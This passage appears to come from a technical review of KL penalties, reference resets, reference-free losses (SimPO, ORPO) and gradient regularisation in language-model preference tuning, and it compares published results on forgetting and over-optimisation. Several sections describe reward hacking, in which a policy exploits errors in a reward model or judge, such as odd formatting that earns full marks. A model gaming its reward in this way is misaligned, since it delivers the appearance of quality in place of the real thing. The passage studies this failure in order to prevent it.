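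How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance as the forward KL divergence on prompts from the new task. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image-recognition experiment, where they could train every network to completion. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% in that experiment.

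In the image experiment, the network had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different solutions were fully accurate. As a more direct test, the researchers worked out which of these solutions was closest to the original network and used it to generate labels for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the solution a model reaches than on the training method.

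But Shenfeld and colleagues trained without an explicit KL penalty, so their results support staying close to the starting policy more than they support the penalty. When answers are rewarded only for being right, reinforcement learning stays fairly close by itself because it reinforces correct answers that the policy already gives. In a simplified setting, they prove that it converges to the fully accurate policy closest to the starting one. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the starting policy with the wrong answers removed. The penalised optimum also approaches this policy as β approaches zero.

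In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting others was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it trains on the policy's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its training data from the current model at the start of each epoch.

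Later results cast doubt on how general these findings are. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that models further from their starting point forgot more on one dataset, but on a biomedical one the relationship was often reversed. Each correlation was based on only six models. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning on one subject at a time. Scores on individual benchmarks fell by as much as 67%, but the average across benchmarks stayed flat because other scores rose. A study that reports only averages could miss such losses.

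The usual penalty may do little to preserve performance on earlier tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO compares the policy with the reference only on prompts from the current task. A model training on mathematics can therefore stay close to the reference on mathematics problems while its answers to medical questions change a lot. The penalty protects an earlier task only if that task's prompts resemble the current ones.

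A fixed reference also cannot protect what the model learns during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful responses from GRPO runs without a penalty, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the starting model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them in their original order finished an average of 12.4 percentage points below the best success rate it had reached on each problem. With shuffled data, the gap was 4.3 points. The chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts was 71.2% with the original order and 77.6% with shuffled data.

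The order matters because a policy's responses change as it improves, and a problem stops providing a training signal once the policy always solves it or always fails it. The policy can then gradually lose skills it is no longer trained on. Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar decline in an unpenalised run on competition mathematics, where accuracy on the hardest types of question rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Shen and colleagues reduced forgetting by mixing earlier successes back into training. A penalty towards the starting model cannot prevent the loss of newly learned skills, because the starting model never had them.

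## Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, even when the change is an improvement. Some developers therefore keep the penalty but replace the reference with the current policy during training, a step called a reference reset. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves from its state at the last reset, rather than its total distance from the starting model.

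Resetting the reference to the current policy after every batch makes the penalty measure distance from π_old, the policy that generated the batch. The penalty then works much like PPO's clipping and doesn't limit the total change. Without resets, it is the ordinary reference penalty. Methods that move the reference fall between these two, and the evidence on whether they reduce over-optimisation is mixed.

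### Soft and hard updates

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies a moving reference to direct alignment methods. It calls the resulting trust region methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses individual responses labelled good or bad instead of comparing pairs. It pushes the log ratio of a good response above the policy's average log ratio and the log ratio of a bad response below it.

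A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update happens at every step and moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's:

θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref.

With α = 0 the reference never moves. If the policy's parameters change at a steady rate, the reference trails them by (1 − α)/α steps, which is 9 steps at α = 0.1 and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8. Ordinary DPO allows a trainer to compute the reference's probabilities once and store them, but this doesn't work when the reference keeps changing. Updating the reference added 3% to 7% to training time compared with versions that also ran the reference during training.

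### The argument from vanishing curvature

DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. Its curvature with respect to m is

β² · σ(βm) · σ(−βm).

The curvature of the loss with respect to the margin m is 0.25β² at the start, when m is zero. By the time βm reaches 4, it is about 0.018β², or 14 times smaller. Gorbatovski and colleagues derive the same flattening with respect to the model's parameters. They suggest that if both recorded responses start becoming less probable during training, the flatter loss makes this hard to reverse, and probability keeps moving to responses outside the data. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

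They present this as a hypothesis, and the argument for it is incomplete. The reference affects DPO's gradient on a pair only through the weight σ(−βm), so a reset cannot change the direction any pair pushes the policy. It returns every weight to one half, so pairs the policy had already separated count as much as pairs it still gets wrong. That could restart the fall in both probabilities just as easily as reverse it. On Rafailov and colleagues' small decision tree, updating the reference did reduce the probability of paths outside the data for DPO and IPO, but KTO did not have that problem there to begin with.

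For IPO, part of the curvature remains even when the loss is low, and a reset instead moves the target margin. The target is 1/(2β) over the current reference, so after a reset the policy is trained to add another 1/(2β) to the margin it has already gained. At β = 0.01, five completed rounds would give a margin of 250 nats over the original model instead of 50. Resets therefore remove the fixed limit on the margin, which was IPO's main advantage over DPO.

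### Benchmark scores and quality at a given KL

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback. One was a base model they had fine-tuned on conversations, and the other was Meta's instruction-tuned model. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at α = 0.8 for soft updates and τ = 32 for hard updates. The standard errors are about 0.8.

| Method | Base: fixed reference | Base: soft | Base: hard | Instruct: fixed reference | Instruct: soft | Instruct: hard |
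|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The gains for DPO and IPO on the base model are large. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from another group's paper and reproduced its set-up, so small differences in training or evaluation may explain part of each gap. They also compared many values of α and τ on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the table shows the best of these settings for DPO and IPO. KTO did better with slower updates, reaching 20.7 at α = 0.6 or τ = 256.

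Scores for DPO and IPO generally rose as the updates became faster, but soft updates with α = 0.9 and hard updates more often than every 16 steps made both training and generation unstable. The reference's lag behind the policy doesn't explain the scores by itself, though. TR-DPO scored only 17.2 with soft updates at α = 0.1, which keep the reference about 9 steps behind, and 27.7 with hard updates every 32 steps (τ = 32), which keep it about 16 steps behind on average.

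A higher score could mean only that the policy was free to move further, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared methods at equal KL from the original model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data at several values of β. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, a moving reference made little difference. At higher KL, scores began to decline with a fixed reference but kept improving with a moving one and reached a higher peak.

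They also compared TR-DPO at β = 0.03 with DPO at β = 0.01, which ended at about the same KL. Both the preferred and the rejected responses remained more probable under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability moved to responses outside the data. TR-DPO's answers were also usually shorter. This comparison is better evidence against over-optimisation than the benchmark scores are, although GPT-4 was the judge in both cases and the authors question whether it is suitable.

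Results on other Pythia models were less consistent. With α = 0.6 and τ = 512, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared updated and fixed references in 36 combinations of method, model size, dataset and update type. The updated version won more of GPT-4's comparisons in 25 combinations and the fixed version won more in 11, eight of which used soft updates. Some losses outside these settings were very large. For example, TR-KTO with τ = 64 won 2.6% of comparisons with KTO on the dialogue data and lost 88.0%.

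One of the successes is also hard to attribute to moving the reference. With hard updates, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate on the TL;DR summaries was well above its loss rate for all three methods (52.5% against 38.2% for IPO). But with about 73,000 pairs and the listed batch size of 128, an epoch lasts only about 570 steps, so with τ = 512 the reference changed just once, when the learning rate had decayed most of the way to zero. It is unclear how a single reset that late could have such a large effect.

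### Adjusting β and keeping the reference

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that TR-DPO loosens the constraint on a schedule, whether or not the policy benefits. Their method, ε-DPO, keeps the original reference and adjusts β for each preference pair. It relies on a consequence of the formula for the penalised optimum:

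π*_(β/λ) ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · (π*_β)^λ.

Blending the current policy with the reference therefore gives an estimate of the policy that a slightly different β would produce. A λ just above 1 corresponds to a weaker penalty, and a λ just below 1 to a stronger one. At each step, the trainer makes both estimates token by token from outputs it has already computed. It lowers β for a pair if a weaker penalty would separate the pair more clearly, and raises β if a stronger one would. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

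If the policies were blended over whole responses, the blended policy's log odds would equal the reference's log odds plus λm. Weakening the penalty would then help exactly when m is positive, so the test nearly amounts to checking whether the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly. This holds only approximately because the blending is done token by token. Pairs that are hard for the model to rank tend to get a higher β, which in DPO also enlarges the gradient. Lee and colleagues did find smaller implicit-reward margins on the pairs whose β their test would raise.

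On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, ε-DPO scored 46.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 36.7 on Arena-Hard, while the better version of TR-DPO scored 43.5 and 34.7. TR-DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction. Lee and colleagues took TR-DPO's scores from its own paper, whose evaluation doesn't quite match theirs. The starting Llama model scores 22.3 on Arena-Hard in one paper and 19.1 in the other, a larger gap than the one between the two methods on that benchmark.

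Lee and colleagues also ran both methods themselves, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data at four values of β. They used PairRM, a small preference model, as the judge. TR-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO or ε-DPO did, and its win rate was lower than ε-DPO's at the same KL. A moving reference may still beat DPO at equal KL, as Gorbatovski and colleagues found, but part of the resulting divergence from the reference appears unnecessary.

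### Averages and resets in reinforcement learning

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (NeurIPS 2023) describes an early reinforcement-learning method that moves the policy and keeps the reference fixed. The method maintains a running average of the policy's parameters. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then restarts the average from the initial model. Each reset pulls the policy part of the way back toward the initial model, without an additional penalty in the objective. In tests ranging from a small translation task to a question-answering chatbot, the method reached higher reward with less drift from the initial model.

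WARP, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, uses a running average of the policy as the reference. It trains several policies this way, merges them, and moves the result partway back to the starting model before repeating. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on self-play in large games, reports that regularising towards an averaged policy has improved performance and stability in preference tuning and in other reinforcement learning.

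An averaged reference restrains the policy in a different way from a fixed one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which uses such a reference for language models, gives the standard approximation for two nearby policies whose parameters differ by δ:

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ.

When the gap δ between the policy's parameters and the reference's is small, the gradient of the penalty is approximately Fδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's outputs. The penalty therefore pulls the policy back in proportion to the gap. With a fixed reference, the pull grows as long as the policy keeps moving away. Suppose instead that the reference is a moving average of the policy's parameters, with the new parameters given a weight of 1% at each step. If the policy moves steadily by v per step, the gap levels off at about 100v and the pull stops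 growing. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it eventually goes.

ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning tasks, brought hard resets to this setting. According to Ackermann and colleagues, its developers reset the reference when the reward stopped improving, because the KL term had grown large enough to dominate the reward. Liu and colleagues, in their work on KL estimators, say the resets stopped the penalty from reducing performance, while the penalty still kept long training stable. They add that ProRL used the k2 loss, one of the versions that give the correct KL gradient on fresh samples.

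### Why resets should make over-optimisation worse

Suppose that each round of training reaches the exact optimum for its reference. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second starts from the result and does the same again. After k rounds,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k·r(x,y)/β).

If a developer resets the reference to the current policy after each round of training, k rounds of exact optimisation against the same reward give the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of β/k. In theory, resets are therefore only a slow way of weakening the penalty, and the developer could get the same policy by starting with a smaller β.

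The earlier example has a dull response A, a good response B, and a response C that the reward model greatly overrates. This table shows the effect of resetting the reference after each round at β = 2.

| Completed rounds | Equivalent β | A | B | C | Mean gold reward | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
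| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.67 | −0.45 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | −0.85 | 0.17 | 3.9 |

A penalty that was close to ideal for one round leads to severe over-optimisation after three. The KL divergence in the training objective is a poor indicator of this. It never exceeds 0.36 nats, because each reset sets it back to zero, while the divergence from the original model reaches 3.9 nats. The divergence in the objective even falls in the fourth round, because the policy has little probability left to move. A trainer who uses resets therefore needs to record the divergence from the original model separately.

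### What happened on TL;DR

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments contradict this prediction. They used the TL;DR summaries and took both the preference labels and the gold reward from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

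| Model | Before preference tuning | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the smallest Pythia model's win rate by 16 points, putting it above the larger Pythia model trained with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they tried 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Over eight rounds, the range used with resets is equivalent to a fixed-reference β of 0.025 to 0.05, so the two methods had roughly the same theoretical optima.

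They tested the equivalence more directly by comparing a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. By about step 1,200, when the formula predicts similar policies, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. They also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the steps where a reset would have occurred. This schedule has the same sequence of optima as the resets. It did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

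These results count against ProRL's original explanation, because a smaller or falling β would also stop the KL term from dominating the reward. In DPO, the probability of preferred responses can fall. Resets cannot be helping GRPO by preventing this, because GRPO has no recorded responses whose probability could fall that way.

The equivalence formula is correct, but it compares exact optima, which 200 steps of training don't reach. Two policies can also earn the same average proxy reward, one by writing better summaries and the other by exploiting errors in the reward model. The path taken during training can determine which one it produces. With a falling β, the penalty always pulls towards the original model. After a reset, it pulls towards the policy from the end of the previous round. Ackermann and colleagues believe this keeps the new policy in a region where the reward model is accurate.

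How they computed the penalty may also matter. They used the TRL library's default KL term as a loss. For GRPO this is normally the k3 estimator, whose gradient minimises the swapped divergence. The equivalence is only approximate for that divergence, but in the three-response example the difference is small and makes resets look slightly worse. Two rounds at β = 2 give the overrated response a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one round at β = 1. Resets could also benefit from keeping the policy near its reference, where the k3 gradient is most accurate. Repeating the comparison with the correct gradient would show whether this contributed to the gain.

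### The explanation by flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the reward around the policy. They call an optimum flat if small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the proxy reward, and sharp if the reward drops quickly. They claim that reward hacking often depends on sharp optima, as when a judge model gives a wrong answer full marks only if the answer has one odd piece of formatting.

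Their theoretical argument connects flatness to the reward model's accuracy in three steps:

- Training that keeps the gradient small tends to end at flat optima.
- At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
- If the gold reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any such pair must involve an error in the proxy.

The last step gives a lower bound. Suppose that the gold rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than G. Let P be the chance of drawing two similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than G. The reward model's loss on the policy's outputs then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

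2 · (σ(K) − σ(G))² · P.

For G = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 10%, this is only 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The bound shows that sharpness implies some error, but it doesn't show that sharpness accounts for most of the error in a real reward model.

Measurements on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fit the argument. Just after each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. The gradient then shrank, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the optimum became less sharp, as measured by the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the parameters. The reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs also fell, so the next round started with a more accurate reward model. Longer rounds gave a better gold reward at the same KL, as the theory predicts, but rounds of 400 steps required too much computation to use throughout. In the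 same study, a direct penalty on the size of the gradient also improved on the KL penalty.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats responses as points in a continuous space and the policy as a bell curve of fixed width over them, whereas a language model produces discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of similarity under which similar responses always have similar gold rewards. That may be reasonable for the style of a summary, but changing one digit can make a correct answer to a mathematics problem wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for reasoning tasks.

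They also acknowledge that an optimum can be flat and still wrong. For instance, a reward model that slightly overvalues length in every response has no sharp peak for this method to avoid. The gradient can even be small because reward hacking is complete. In the three-response example, it is nearly zero once the policy gives response C every time, because no other responses are left for comparison. Gradients and reward-model loss fell together in these runs, but in other settings a developer could not safely assume that falling gradients mean falling loss.

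### Where resets did not help

On TL;DR, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was the one clear exception, scoring 82.5% with a fixed reference and 82.0% with resets. Its fixed-reference score was already by far the highest, so there may have been less over-optimisation for resets to correct.

TR-DPO also gained little in the same experiments. It was slightly worse than DPO on both Pythia models and 1 to 2 points better on both Qwen models, a much weaker result than Gorbatovski and colleagues reported for Llama 3. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks for resets to avoid. If so, the flat-optima argument cannot justify TR-DPO or explain its gains on Llama 3.

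Resets also did no better overall than a fixed reference in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with general instructions. The table gives the win rates.

| Policy size | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The whole process, including supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, was run three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The fixed reference scored higher in two of the three runs, but the averages were almost identical, at 30.4% and 30.6%. Resets did best with the most accurate of the three reward models, scoring 42.4% against 38.5% for the fixed reference. With the least accurate, they scored 22.3% against 25.1%. A safeguard against a faulty reward should help most when the reward model is least accurate, and resets showed the opposite pattern, though three runs are too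 few to establish it.

The instruction runs were also short. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at 200-step intervals, and all runs used early stopping. In the TL;DR experiments, resets had more time to take effect and more over-optimisation to prevent. Those experiments also used a reward model trained on about 278,000 comparisons, against 86,000 or fewer for the instruction task.

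### What remains of the original model

In theory, the original reference never disappears. After k completed rounds, the log odds between two responses are

log[π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + k·(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β.

The original model's contribution stays the same while the reward's contribution grows with every round. At β = 0.3, a response that the original model gives a probability of one in a million needs a reward 3.9 higher to become as likely, after one round, as a response it gives a probability of 0.5. After eight rounds, a reward 0.5 higher is enough. Eventually the original model matters only where rewards are equal or where it gave a response zero probability.

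Real training preserves less than this, because each reset also builds the last round's errors into the reference. Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward and start with odds of 3 to 1, but training drifts to 6 to 1 during the first round. A fixed reference would keep pulling the odds back towards 3 to 1. After a reset, the penalty pulls them towards 6 to 1 instead, and further drift starts from there. The same applies to a skill that the policy has partly forgotten. But the penalty can help to preserve newly gained skills, because the new reference has them too.

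Gorbatovski and colleagues found little sign of lost abilities in their Llama 3 experiments. On MixEval, a set of questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the base model averaged 71.2 after DPO, and 71.1 and 71.3 after the two versions of TR-DPO. Those runs lasted one epoch, with about 14 resets in the hard-update version. Ackermann and colleagues judged their TL;DR policies only on summaries, so their large gains could have come with losses on other tasks.

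## Removing the penalty and using other safeguards

A reference reset changes the model the penalty is measured from, but many developers have removed the penalty altogether. In direct alignment, this saves them from running a second model and lets the loss score a response by the probability the policy itself assigns to it. With verifiable rewards, they remove the penalty because a checker stays about as accurate however far the policy moves. These methods still need something to keep the policy's text sensible, which is often a detail of the loss, the data or the learning rate.

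### SimPO

DPO's implicit reward can rank a pair correctly even though the policy still finds the rejected response more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token. Their method, SimPO, uses this average as the reward and needs no reference policy:

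L_SimPO = −E[log σ((κ/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (κ/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)].

Here |y| is the number of tokens in response y, κ (β in the paper) scales the reward, and γ is a target margin. Values of κ between 2 and 2.5 and of γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well. With κ = 2 and γ = 1, the loss on a pair falls to log 2 once the preferred response's tokens are on average 1.65 times as probable as the rejected response's. A higher ratio lowers the loss further, so γ does not cap the margin as IPO's target does.

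Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of this loss from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus instead of a reference penalty. The policy that maximises E[r] + κ·H(π) is

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/κ) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in DPO, leaves κ·[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] inside σ. This is DPO with a uniform reference, which assigns every string of tokens the same probability.

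Length normalisation and the margin γ do not follow from that derivation, but SimPO depends on them. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, and the preferred response has 100 tokens while the rejected one has 50. Their total log-probabilities are −100 and −50. A loss on the totals would push the policy to make the long response more probable than the short one, which takes a large change to every token's probability. In DPO, the reference cancels this difference because both log ratios start at zero. SimPO cancels it by averaging, since both averages are −1. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models.

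| Loss | Mistral, fine-tuned base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO, no length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without length normalisation, the models wrote long, repetitive answers.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policies stayed reasonably close to the starting model, as measured on held-out preferred responses. They credit a small learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and the tendency of large models to learn new data without forgetting the old. None of these factors sets a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the policy's text degenerates.

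Removing the reference model saves a modest amount of computation. SimPO ran about 20% faster than DPO and used about 10% less memory, but the DPO trainer in this comparison ran the reference model throughout training. A DPO trainer that computes the reference model's probabilities beforehand needs no more memory than SimPO.

### ORPO, and what happens after equal tuning

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in one loss. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that log p is the average used in SimPO. The loss on a pair is

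L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ · log σ(log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)]).

The term −log p_w is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. It keeps that response probable, and so serves much of the purpose of the reference policy. The other term, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities because the latter suppresses the rejected response too strongly when the model has not yet adapted to the task. For example, if p_w = 0.8 and the log ratio must reach 2, p_l has to fall to 0.11 with probabilities but only to 0.35 with odds.

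ORPO appeared to beat DPO in early results, but Liu and colleagues showed in their study of reference policies that lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.01 reverses the ranking. Meng and colleagues also found that ORPO scored below DPO in all four of their set-ups, by 0.4 to 11.8 points, when both methods started from the same fine-tuned model.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared a larger group of direct methods on equal terms. They gave ORPO a separate supervised stage and a scale on its log odds, and both changes improved it. The separate stage makes sense because the odds term, when expanded, already contains −log p_w, so the original loss includes the supervised fine-tuning loss twice. They tried at least six scales and four learning rates for every method on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.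 After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended more on whether a loss compared the two responses in a pair or scored each one separately than on whether it used a reference.

This conflicts with the results of Meng and colleagues, who also tuned their baselines but found that SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in all four set-ups. Differences in tuning can easily produce gaps of that size, as DPO's sensitivity to β shows. Dropping the reference from offline training is therefore workable, but there is only weak evidence that it improves quality.

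### Why an entropy bonus fails in reinforcement learning

SimPO's success offline raises the question of whether the same objective works when the policy generates its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on the TL;DR summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used RLOO, a method without a critic that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. One set of runs had the usual reference penalty. In the other, the reward was

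r(x,y) − (κ/|y|) · log π(y|x),

which pays the policy for variety and again divides by length, since otherwise the policy could collect the bonus by writing more.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the reference penalty was stable, while every model trained with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised. A tenfold lower rate stabilised the smallest and largest models. The smallest then improved on its starting point, but did just as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at all six bonus strengths, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its starting point. Tightening PPO's clipping range to 10⁻⁴ did not help.

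The reference penalty grows as the policy drifts into text to which the reference assigns low probability, and this pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus rewards text to which the policy itself assigns low probability, so it doesn't counter this drift and can even increase with it. The bonus rose in the runs that over-optimised and shrank in the stable ones.

The three-response example shows the same weakness in the target itself. Response B is good, and C is a rare response that the reward model greatly overrates. With an entropy bonus of κ = 2, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.74 and has a mean gold reward of −0.57. With a reference penalty of β = 2 instead, C's probability is 0.06 and the mean gold reward is 0.32. No value of κ raises the mean gold reward above zero, because without the reference policy the objective has no information that C is rare.

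Çağatan and Akgün think SimPO avoids this offline because it trains only on recorded responses and because γ replaces most of what the reference contributes. In their DPO run, the reference margins stayed within a narrow range, so a single fixed number could replace them. They tested one task with one run per setting, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model may be partly chance. But the difference between the two objectives at the higher learning rate was large and appeared at all three model sizes. They also report that they could not reproduce the published results for χPO.

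### Reasoning models and agents

Training without a reference penalty has become common when rewards are verifiable. DAPO, an openly published 2025 recipe for reasoning models, left the penalty out. Ackermann and colleagues list the technical reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open-weight model families from 2025, among those that describe training without it. Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the later GLM-5 also omits it "to accelerate RL improvement".

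DeepSeek-V3.2 kept a corrected KL term, but accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 differ. Ackermann and colleagues say it kept the penalty for stability, while Lambert writes that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. These writers may be classifying the same term differently, since a loss can penalise distance from the policy that generated the batch without using the original model.

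A policy trained without the penalty is still restrained in other ways. Lambert shows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model trained with β = 0 for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed, while its KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy, but notes that developers still watch the KL because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He also argues that training on the policy's own outputs is itself a form of regularisation. In a navigation task he cites, researchers trained models on directions such as "north" and tested them on directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

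Lambert observed in 2026 that regularisation was returning, but with a different purpose. The new methods limit drift from the policy that generated the training data, rather than from the original model. Models that use tools act over many turns, and the policy that the trainer updates may no longer match the one that generated the data. Developers often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two round numbers differently. A long episode may also begin under one set of weights and end under another. In TMax, the terminal-agent recipe that ended up with β = 0, training was stable with fewer than 5 assistant turns and grew less stable beyond 10.

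Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization replaces PPO's limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one with a limit on the difference between them. With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, which is outside that range, although the probability has changed by only 0.0009. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.74, the ratio is 0.82, which PPO permits, although the probability has changed by 0.16. The new method ignores the gradient from tokens where the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use similar filters.

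These filters cannot replace the reference penalty where the reward is unreliable because, like PPO's clipping, they still allow the policy to move arbitrarily far from the reference policy in small steps. They suit verifiable rewards because the main danger there is unstable training.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the penalty on distance from the reference policy with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They hope this will steer the policy away from the sharp peaks in the proxy reward that they associate with reward hacking.

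Let θ be the policy's parameters, L the training loss (the negative of the expected reward) and g its gradient. The new loss is

L(θ) + (μ/2) · ‖g‖²,

where μ sets the strength. The gradient of the added term is μ·H·g, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. For a language model H is far too large to compute, but H·g is simply the rate at which the gradient changes along the direction g. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

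H·g ≈ [∇L(θ + ε·g) − g] / ε.

One training step then works as follows.

1. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer computes g.
2. The trainer temporarily moves the parameters to θ + ε·g, with ε = 0.001.
3. It computes the gradient again at this point, using the same responses.
4. It restores the original parameters and updates them with g + μ·[∇L(θ + ε·g) − g]/ε.

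Strictly, step 3 needs new responses from the shifted policy, but Ackermann and colleagues found that reusing the old ones worked. They also clip both gradients and leave the embedding and output layers unshifted. On their mathematics task, the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, but generating responses took 7.4 seconds, so each step took only about 1% longer. The method needs no reference model. The correction in the published equation is half as large as the one in the published code, so a value of μ copied from one will have a different effect in the other.

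If two peaks have equal height but one has ten times the curvature, then at the same short distance from the top, the sharper peak has a gradient ten times as large and a penalty a hundred times as large. At the top, both gradients are zero. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from climbing a sharp peak but does not push it off one it has already reached.

The main test used AlpacaFarm, the general-instruction task on which Ackermann and colleagues had compared the penalty with resets. The table shows the win rates from that comparison alongside those for gradient regularisation, whose strength they also tuned.

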